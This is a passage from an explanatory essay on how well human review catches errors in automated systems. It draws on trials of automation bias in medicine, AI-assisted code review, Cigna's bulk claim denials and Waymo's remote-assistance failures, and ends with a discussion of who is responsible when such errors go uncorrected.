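Later trials found the same weakness when doctors used language models. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial from 2025, physicians who had completed AI training diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's suggestions and were free to reject them. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Average accuracy was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. If the errors lowered accuracy only on the three cases that contained them, the difference on those cases was about 23 percentage points.

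Doctors can also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. Reviewers therefore have to judge when to trust the system, because distrusting everything it produces would waste much of its value.

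In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so a student's rating of the AI's influence did not show whether it had made them more or less accurate.

Evidence from clinical practice is more encouraging. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helped prepare patients' visits to specialists. The researchers tested whether software could identify, from doctors' notes, which doctors had received the chatbot's help, and it did little better than guessing. The doctors therefore do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments, but this does not show how they responded when the chatbot was wrong.

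Review can also remove most errors when the reviewer knows what the output should contain. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A doctor who checks a note was present at the consultation, whereas a claims reviewer has only the file. Omissions were still harder to find than incorrect statements, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

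### Rare errors are harder to find

Most of these experiments contain far more errors than a reviewer would see at work. Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 images, and the trial of AI-trained physicians put errors in half of the cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used equal numbers of mammograms from women with and without cancer, although nearly all women in ordinary screening are healthy. Researchers do this because a realistic set would need thousands of cases to include a few errors.

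People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. After many normal cases, a person expects the next one to be normal too and may stop looking sooner.

A better system can make its remaining errors harder for people to catch. If the insurer's system made a tenth as many errors, only about one flagged claim in 22 would be wrong, instead of one in three. Among claims that the monitor does not flag, only about one in 155 is wrong already.

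The experiments may underestimate automation bias, because a radiologist who sees several obviously bad suggestions within an hour has reason to become suspicious, whereas a claims reviewer may see a hundred good decisions before a bad one. On the other hand, participants in an experiment know that no patient will suffer from their mistakes, so they may check less carefully than they would at work.

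### Do people and AI do better together?

Human review can miss many errors and still improve results, so researchers also compare people and machines working together with each working alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was roughly 0.23 times the typical spread of individual results (Hedges' g = −0.23).

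Combining people with the AI brought a gain when the people were better at the task, but the combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This is probably because people who are good at a task can recognise the AI's mistakes, while less skilled people overrule it when it is right.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because the other experiments didn't test the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each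 stage.

If the insurer compared its new process with its old reviewers, it would probably see an improvement and might credit the reviewers' oversight. To find out whether the reviewers improve the system's decisions, it would have to compare the whole process with those decisions before review. Results also varied widely between experiments, so a particular insurer cannot rely on the average to predict its own result.

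### Code review under a growing workload

Software companies have long relied on developers to review each other's proposed changes, called pull requests, before they become part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a company whose technology chief told developers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

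Human review did not keep pace with the total number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. A typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

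When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. This suggests that workload, rather than special trust in AI, reduced human review.

Despite this, reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of all pull requests than before. That share would probably have risen if AI had suddenly introduced many changes so bad that teams had to withdraw them. Developers who submitted AI-written changes were also no more likely to follow them with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

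But a revert rate cannot show how many errors the reviewers missed:

- Someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change, and a fault that nobody notices produces no revert.
- Developers often repair a fault with a further change and leave the original in place.
- Code that is hard to understand may cause trouble only months later, when someone needs to alter it.
- A constant share of a growing total means more reverts. Developers in the study made an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts, while their total output grew 1.8-fold.

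The company also had generous AI budgets and a lot of new code, so its results may be better than average. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out slower damage.

Other data also suggest less thorough human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Better code could explain part of this drop. In the open-source projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes made jointly by a person and an AI closed without any explicit review, and human reviewers cannot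 catch errors in changes they don't read.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna were formally responsible for denials, but by some accounts had very little to do. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described a Cigna process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Software checked whether the code for a test or treatment and the patient's diagnosis were on a list of accepted combinations. If they were not, the claim went to a company doctor to sign the denial.

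Internal documents indicated that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 of them, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. Former employees said that the doctors signed denials in batches without opening patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor told the reporters. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards of how many cases they had handled.

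Nick van Terheyden, a physician insured through Cigna, received one of these denials for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency, though van Terheyden could hardly have documented one without a test. The denial stood until an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified, seven months after it took place.

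Cigna disputed the report. The Cigna Group's *The Facts about Cigna Healthcare's Claims Review Process* describes PxDx as simple code-matching technology that uses no AI and applies to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. The company says that it automatically pays 94% of the claims that go through the process, and that doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code. It adds that the check happens after treatment, so nobody is denied care, and that most patients pay nothing extra. These points suggest that the harm was limited, but they do not show how carefully anyone reviewed the denials.

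Appeals do not show how many denials were wrong either. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) put the success rate of appeals by Cigna customers at about 80%. Even if both figures are right, they do not show whether the other 95% of denials were correct, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Some appeals may also have succeeded because they included new information.

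Customers sued Cigna in California in 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed. Cigna had argued that it met the requirement for a doctor's decision because its doctors used the software. *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (Courthouse News, 2025) reports that Drozd rejected the argument that an algorithm may decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He dismissed another claim because the customers had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. At this stage a judge decides only whether a claim is plausible.

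In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the figure of 1.2 seconds inaccurate and said its doctors could approve a denial after looking at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information on the claim. The dispute over how the doctors reviewed claims remains open. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The two sides proposed to argue until March 2027 about whether the customers may sue as a group, and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027.

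### Can required oversight make matters worse?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies ask of them. Green argues that such policies can give the public a false sense of security and let a government point to the human overseer when it adopts a faulty system. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that the oversight works before they rely on it. In comments to the Financial Times summarised by the Ford School (2025), Green noted that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

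If ProPublica's account is accurate, the Cigna case fits this argument well. The doctors' signatures made the denials look like medical judgements and cost far less than real reviews would have. The doctors reportedly had little time, saw little of the evidence and were scored on how many cases they handled. Reviewers elsewhere may have enough time and information but lack the authority to change a decision, as with the invented insurer's appeals staff, who could not edit the clinic's database entry.

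One reply to Green is that some reviews work, such as the checks of speech-recognition notes. Clinicians also review actively when they have to send a text under their own name. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, hospital staff in pilot projects used few AI-drafted replies to patients, and nearly all the drafts needed editing.

This evidence counters the claim that people cannot oversee machines at all, but Green's demand for evidence still applies. A doctor who approves 50 denials in ten seconds satisfies a rule requiring a human signature just as a careful doctor does. An organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch before it can count the reviewers as a safeguard.

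### How could reviewers catch more?

The most direct way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant some in their work. Dratsch and colleagues used the same principle to measure their radiologists. The insurer could add 200 wrong decisions with known right answers to its reviewers' normal work, and make sure that no claimant receives a letter about them. If reviewers correct 120, their catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about seven percentage points. With 12 reviewers, each would see only about 17 planted errors, too few to rank individuals fairly. The planted errors must resemble real ones, since reviewers may catch a crude error but miss a clinic matched to the wrong database entry.

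Judging before seeing the AI's answer gives the reviewer an independent opinion to compare with it. The 26 students whose accuracy worsened had ranked the diagnoses themselves before seeing the AI's answer, so this does not remove automation bias. The study had no group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so it cannot show whether judging first reduced the harm. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists also rated mammograms before and after seeing AI output. Some changed their rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is how review should work. When only their confidence changed, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

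The clearest practical benefit is a record of the reviewer's first opinion. The insurer can count how often reviewers abandon a correct opinion after seeing the system's answer, and can send disagreements to someone else. Reviews take longer, however, because the reviewer has to work through the claim without a proposed answer.

A second reader helps most when the two readers make different mistakes. If each independently caught 60% of the 2,400 flagged errors, together they would catch 84%, and 984 errors would remain in total, compared with 1,560 with one reader. If the second reader caught only 20% of what the first had missed, 1,368 would remain. Two people who look at the same wrong database entry are likely to miss the same error. The second reader would also have to check about 5,800 claims that the first had left unchanged. The insurer's 12 reviewers can handle 9,600 claims a month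 and already have 7,250 flagged ones, so the insurer would need about five more reviewers.

Dividing the work between people and AI may use people's time better. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The insurer's system could check dates and sums while a person reads the doctor's notes and contributes information the system lacks. The finding is a correlation across experiments, and tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways that affect the results.

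Compared with working alone, people gained more from AI in experiments where it explained its answers. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Both can be true, because an explanation that makes people accept more of the AI's answers will raise their accuracy if most of those answers are right, even if they catch fewer of its errors. An insurer that adds explanations should therefore measure what share of planted errors reviewers catch, as well as their overall accuracy.

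Limiting reviewers' caseloads is plausible but has less direct evidence behind it. He et al. observed that reviewers wrote no more comments when their workload doubled, but did not test whether they would have caught more faults under a limit. Each of the insurer's reviewers has about 12 minutes per claim at 800 claims a month, and would have about six at 1,600. The insurer could plant errors at both workloads and compare the catch rates before deciding on a limit. It should also record how long each review takes, because 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file, although a long review may still be careless.

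## What happened when robotaxis needed help from people?

The insurer's reviewers have about 12 minutes for each claim, and a claim can wait in a queue until someone is free. A robotaxi that cannot determine whether to cross a junction may block traffic while it waits, so robotaxi companies employ people, often in another state or country, to answer cars' requests for help within seconds. At Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, this arrangement failed once because too many requests arrived at the same time and once because a person gave a wrong answer. Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven into closed freeway lanes, partly because the software did not recognise the closures.

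### How a car asks for help

Waymo calls the service remote assistance. Its agents do not watch over particular cars, as the company explains in *Advice, not control* (2026). A typical exchange has four steps:

1. The driving software meets an ambiguous situation and sends a question.
2. The question goes to a free agent who has passed a test for that type of request.
3. The agent answers, or suggests a path around an obstacle.
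4. The software decides whether to use the advice, and the agent moves on to another car.

The software keeps control of the car throughout. At the insurer, by contrast, the reviewer takes over the decision.

A driverless vehicle also needs a safe way to behave if nobody answers its request for help. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to make a safe manoeuvre in that situation, such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), one of seven company replies to a US senator's inquiry. Waymo's reply says that a car that loses its connection similarly finds a suitable place to pull over. Waymo added that its cars sometimes request help even when they could confidently proceed, and that they resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent responds.

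In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Half of them worked in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. A team based only in the US dealt with collisions, police and towing.

On average, the agents on duty could answer three or four questions per ride, which makes these numbers less alarming than they may look. The fleet provided over 400,000 rides a week, or about 34 rides an hour for each agent on duty. An agent can give 120 answers an hour if each takes 30 seconds, which is an assumption because Waymo says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds". This average doesn't show whether the agents could keep up in an hour when every car has the same problem.

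### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was making the safest choice, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed some answers, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service and told its cars to park.

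The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) gives a harsher account, reporting that over 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

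Both accounts could be true, since a car can cross several dark signals and get stuck at the next. Neither shows how many cars were waiting for an agent and how many were caught in the traffic jam.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a backlog can form. Suppose 1,500 cars ask a question at once and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seventy agents give 140 answers a minute, so they need about 11 minutes to answer every car once. If each car then reaches another dark signal after two minutes and asks again, it waits almost nine minutes there too. The result changes completely if cars ask at only one signal in ten. They would then send about 75 requests a minute, roughly half of what the agents can handle. (The 70 agents are the figure for February, since Waymo has not published how many were working during the blackout, and they also served other cities.)

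The insurer's backlog in the earlier example grew over months, which left time to hire reviewers or raise the threshold. Here, requests from across the fleet exceeded staff capacity within one afternoon or evening because they had a common cause. Staffing for the average number of requests does not protect against such a surge, and neither does an accurate estimate of how often a single car needs help.

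Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small and which had worked in smaller outages. It now gives the cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings. The safety of the change depends on how often the agents' answers had prevented a mistake, a figure Waymo has not published.

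### Who has to move a stopped car?

The blackout also overloaded the telephone line that firefighters and police use to reach Waymo. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, city officials complained of slow and unreliable responses, including one that took almost an hour. The blackout caused both the calls and the cars' requests for help, so the line was slowest when the emergency services most needed it.

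Officials told the hearing that removing stopped robotaxis was not the city's job and that emergency crews should attend to emergencies. Waymo's representatives acknowledged this, agreed that the company relied too much on those crews, and apologised for the disruption. There was little disagreement about who should move the cars, but Waymo had not been able to move them quickly enough. First responders dealt directly with at least two of the 63 cars that people had to retrieve.

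Remote agents had a duty to help but could not have driven the stalled cars away. In its reply to the Senate inquiry, Waymo described a tool that lets specially trained agents prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, but only to get it off the edge of a fast road. By February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. A firefighter beside a stalled car might have been able to move it, but had no duty to do so.

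Waymo told the hearing that it had adjusted its software, given its hotline staff more training and started sorting problems by urgency. It declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote agents it had for each car, or when it would have more capacity. Without those numbers, the city cannot tell whether another blackout would cause the same problems.

### School buses in Austin

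In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm (a folding stop sign), because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then set off too early.

Waymo explained the problem in a recall notice filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. According to the notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature to keep cars from getting in the way of buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car then drove on to clear the way. The old feature had caused no such trouble until another part of the system changed, an interaction of the kind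 Sculley and colleagues warned about.

Waymo's field monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, and engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such cases. Between 5 and 17 November the company installed a correction on all 3,067 affected cars. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. When it decided on a formal recall on 2 December, the correction was already in place, so no car had to go to a workshop.

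Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo considered its corrections sufficient and refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts. But by late January the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses, some of them after the December recall, according to Education Week (2026). Cameras on the buses had recorded the incidents, so the district could tell whether the correction worked without relying on Waymo.

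### A right stop and a wrong answer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, describes one of the later incidents in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up children with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out, but hit nobody.

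The software had behaved correctly until a person gave it a wrong answer. This is the reverse of what happened in the studies of automation bias, where a machine's wrong suggestions misled people.

Waymo says that its software can reject unsafe advice, and it may well do so when a suggested path would cross a cyclist's, because the car can detect the cyclist for itself. The car could not check the answer about the bus in this way, because it was relying on the agent for the very fact it would have needed. One remedy would be to prevent a single "No" from releasing a car that had already stopped for a possible school bus. A second agent could confirm the answer, or the car could wait until the bus moved off. Either would cause some needless delays, but these seem minor compared with the risk to a child.

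The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No". The agency published a preliminary account in March 2026, while it was still investigating this and similar incidents in Austin. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, three while the Waymo car was stopping or waiting on the other side of the road and one just before the agent replied.

The incident also suggests why a recall can correct a fault without ending the violations. The November update addressed a software fault that wrongly classified cars as blocking a bus, but it could not prevent an agent's mistake. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026), an inquiry into whether an earlier recall was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025,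 when every car had the update. According to the blog Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Later changes may therefore have worked, but a citation requires someone to report the car, and NHTSA has not yet reached a conclusion.

### Closed freeway lanes

The next failures happened on freeways, where a car has much less time to get help from a person. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first, in April 2026, when six cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and entered freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about planned closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane, and Waymo restricted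 freeway driving again.

Waymo said this happened because its software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. It recalled 3,871 cars and had updated all of them by 29 June. The new software was meant to make the cars better at recognising construction zones, rank those zones above other hazards and slow the cars down inside them. It also let remote agents do more once a car had entered a construction zone.

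More help from agents is useful only after the car has detected a problem. A car that misidentifies a closed lane as open won't request help with it, just as the insurer's system never escalates a claim that it gets wrong with high confidence. Waymo also told the Senate inquiry that remote assistance is not meant for avoiding collisions in real time.

Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times. According to the recall notice quoted by Wilkins (2026) in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Waymo updated the software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", but a few days later three cars drove into lanes closed off with cones. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, gives the date as 9 November. The next day, another car tried to overtake a rolling roadblock. In a rolling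 roadblock, police cars weave slowly across all lanes with their lights on to hold back traffic, as Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called their repeated entries into active construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers and equipment were present. Waymo stopped freeway trips in the rest of the country too. On 19 November it filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. Its only remedy so far for the problem with closed lanes is to keep the cars off freeways while it works on a permanent fix.

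The second recall concerns junctions where a person directs the traffic, as police did during the blackout. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished the update for this recall on 6 November.

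| Problem | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| School buses | Update on all cars by 17 November 2025 | Most of the incidents NHTSA identified |
| Freeway construction, Phoenix | Restrictions, then better information on closures, from April 2026 | Seven entries near San Francisco on 18 May |
| Freeway construction | Update on all cars by 29 June 2026 | Eight entries from 1 October to 6 November |
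| Closed freeway lanes | Update on 6 November 2026 | Three entries on 9 November |
| Closed freeway lanes | No freeway trips, from mid-November 2026 | Permanent remedy still in development |

Each update may have prevented some entries. The June recall covered only the fifth generation of Waymo's system, while the November recall also covers the sixth, so some of the later cars may never have had the June software. But the table shows that installing an update on every car is poor evidence that the problem is gone.

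Eight entries in 37 days is about one every four and a half days. By the rule of three, Waymo would need about 14 days without an entry to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all, and about 139 days to be as confident that it had fallen by nine tenths. These figures assume that the amount of freeway driving stays the same and that entries are independent of one another. Several cars often made the same mistake on the same day, so the real waiting times would be longer. Simulations and tests on closed roads can shorten them if they include the kinds of closure that cars will meet.

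### What other companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they use remote workers. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

Waymo called the number a trade secret and said it would reveal little anyway, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility replied that companies count such sessions differently, so comparisons could mislead. Both objections have some force, but a company could still publish how long cars wait for an answer at the busiest times and how often agents are wrong. Both figures are directly relevant to what happened in San Francisco and Austin, and Waymo already measures its agents' correctness and speed. Motional did report that unusual stationary obstacles now account for about 6% of its remote sessions, down from about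 90% in 2022, because its cars have become better at getting around them.

The companies also differ in what a remote worker can do and how long a signal takes to travel one way:

| Company | Can a remote worker drive the vehicle? | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | No | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | No | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
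| Nuro | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | 150 in the US, 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | No | At worst 333 |

Markey's office treats these delays as a serious risk and cites research in which a delay of 300 milliseconds could make remote driving dangerous. That matters for Tesla, whose workers can steer a car, though only from a standstill and at low speed. It matters much less when an agent only advises the car, because the agent needs seconds to read a question and answer it, and another tenth of a second makes little difference. During the blackout, the delays came from requests waiting in a queue.

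Markey's office also criticised Waymo as the only company with agents abroad, who need a local driving licence but not an American one. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and gives the most complex tasks only to staff in the US. The agent who wrongly answered "No" in the Austin incident was in Michigan, so the error is not evidence against the Philippine centres, although knowledge of American rules could well matter for a question about a school bus. The incident is more relevant to the office's finding that every company gave assurances that its software would ignore dangerous advice, since in Austin the software followed such advice.

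Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described the most direct protection against a blackout. It monitors how busy its remote workers are and, if necessary, adds staff, moves requests to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. Reducing the number of robotaxis limits demand for remote help before a queue forms, but it may come too late if a power cut hits hundreds of cars that are already carrying passengers.

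### How do these failures compare with Waymo's safety record?

In its reply to Markey, Waymo reported that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars were in 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in the same areas. Rivers cites a more recent company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes. Both figures come from Waymo, which also chose the comparison. If they are even roughly right, replacing all its rides with human-driven ones would probably increase the number of serious injuries.

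Known entries into closed freeway lanes are also rare for the distance driven. At February's rate of four million miles a week, Waymo's fleet would have covered about 23 million miles between 1 October and 9 November, or roughly two million for each of the 11 entries. The rate per freeway mile must be higher, but Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for that period.

Crash statistics leave out most of the harm in these episodes, though. They do not count a robotaxi that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes, or one that passes a school bus without hitting a child. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the 11 freeway entries. Even if the entries were independent, so few would show with 95% confidence only that the chance of a collision is below about 24% per entry.

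On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. NHTSA recorded minor injuries, as reported by Waymo. Both NHTSA and the NTSB opened investigations, which Reuters still listed without a result in late November. Nothing published so far connects the crash with remote assistance.

Cars with a low average crash rate can also pose a high risk in one kind of driving. Road workers behind a row of cones depend on every driver to stay out of the closed lane, and a good record on city streets does not protect them. California's ban applied only to that kind of driving, taking Waymo's cars off the freeways but letting them continue to carry passengers on other roads.

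## Who ends up with an error that was assigned to nobody?

When Waymo's cars stalled in San Francisco, the city and the company agreed on who should move them. The invented insurer's system matches the clinic to the wrong database entry, and there is no agreement on who should correct the error. Unless someone does, the patient who receives the forty-first denial has to pay for the physiotherapy, go without it or appeal.

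### How teams lose track of an error

This can happen even if every team does its job well, because each team receives different information and controls different things:

| Team | What reaches it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Model team | Test scores | The model |
| Operations | Escalated claims and crashed jobs | Staffing and thresholds |
| Customer support | Complaints | Nothing in the system |
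| Appeals | Contested denials | One decision at a time |
| Database team | Clinics' requests to update their details | Clinic entries |
| Supplier | Fault reports from insurers | The matching software |

Support staff forward the clinic's complaints to the appeals office, which reverses the denials. The model team's accuracy figure stays at 97% because one clinic's claims hardly affect it. Operations staff never see the claims because the system assigns them high confidence. The database team could correct the entry in minutes, but the clinic doesn't know it is wrong and hasn't asked for a change. If someone tells the supplier, it points to a contract that makes the insurer responsible for checking outputs. Each of these responses is reasonable, but none corrects the entry, so the forty-first patient also gets a denial letter.

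Research on AI teams describes similar problems, although it explains how they arise better than how often they occur. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (2026) argues that teams built around AI lack named owners for failures that arise where components meet or where one step feeds the next. It matches each type of failure to a documented incident, such as a company chatbot that told a customer about a policy that did not exist. These incidents show that such failures happen, but not that a named owner would have prevented them.

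Developers may also concentrate on the part of the system they can repair. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports interviews with developers of software that uses AI models. When asked about "AI safety", the developers consistently talked about specific engineering problems in their own products, such as invented answers and privacy leaks. That focus is sensible for a developer, but the insurer's clinic problem involves a database, a matching program and an appeals office, and is not clearly a fault in any one product.

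*HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for teams of people and AI, states that postmortems cannot identify clear owners for errors in AI-generated work, and that teams learn to avoid blame instead of learning from the failure. This is too strong as a general claim. In its postmortems, Anthropic traced most of the faults to particular changes and said what it would do differently. But Anthropic controlled both the models and the servers, whereas the insurer depends on a supplier and several departments.

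### The problem of many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty in government, which he called the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Thompson proposed asking what each person contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses it. He rejected simply blaming the person at the top, who may have known nothing about the matter, or blaming everyone equally, which hides the differences between them.

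At the insurer, a clerk once mistyped the clinic's address, and a programmer wrote a rule that accepts the nearest match. A manager bought the system because of its 97% accuracy. The appeals staff noticed the pattern but could not edit the database. Most of these people have a good excuse. The manager's is weaker, because anyone who introduces such a system can foresee that it will make mistakes, and this manager gave nobody the job of following them up. Thompson's method would therefore identify the manager, but only after an investigation that the insurer has no plan to hold.

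Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996) and described three further obstacles to accountability. People regard bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for what it does. The term "residual error" could encourage the first of these. Some errors will remain after testing, but that does not excuse the insurer for leaving a known one in place.

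Even a complete record of who contributed to a failure would not settle who should now deal with it, as *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) points out in discussing programs that people write with AI. A team still has to decide who can stop a release, who must question the evidence that it is ready, and who investigates, repairs and explains a failure. These may be different people. The programmer who wrote the insurer's matching rule may have left years ago, so a current employee has to be responsible for repairing it.

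### Is there a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that a learning machine may act in ways for which neither its maker nor its user can fairly be blamed. People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could control it and foresee what it would do, but a machine that learns from data may follow patterns that nobody wrote or knows about. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

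A better example of this gap than the clinic's denials would be a model that has learned from old claims that physiotherapy starting more than six weeks after an operation is usually not covered, and then denies the claim of a patient who started late because of an infection. Nobody wrote that rule or could have predicted this particular denial. In the clinic's case, an engineer could easily have foreseen that a nearest-match rule would sometimes pick the wrong clinic.

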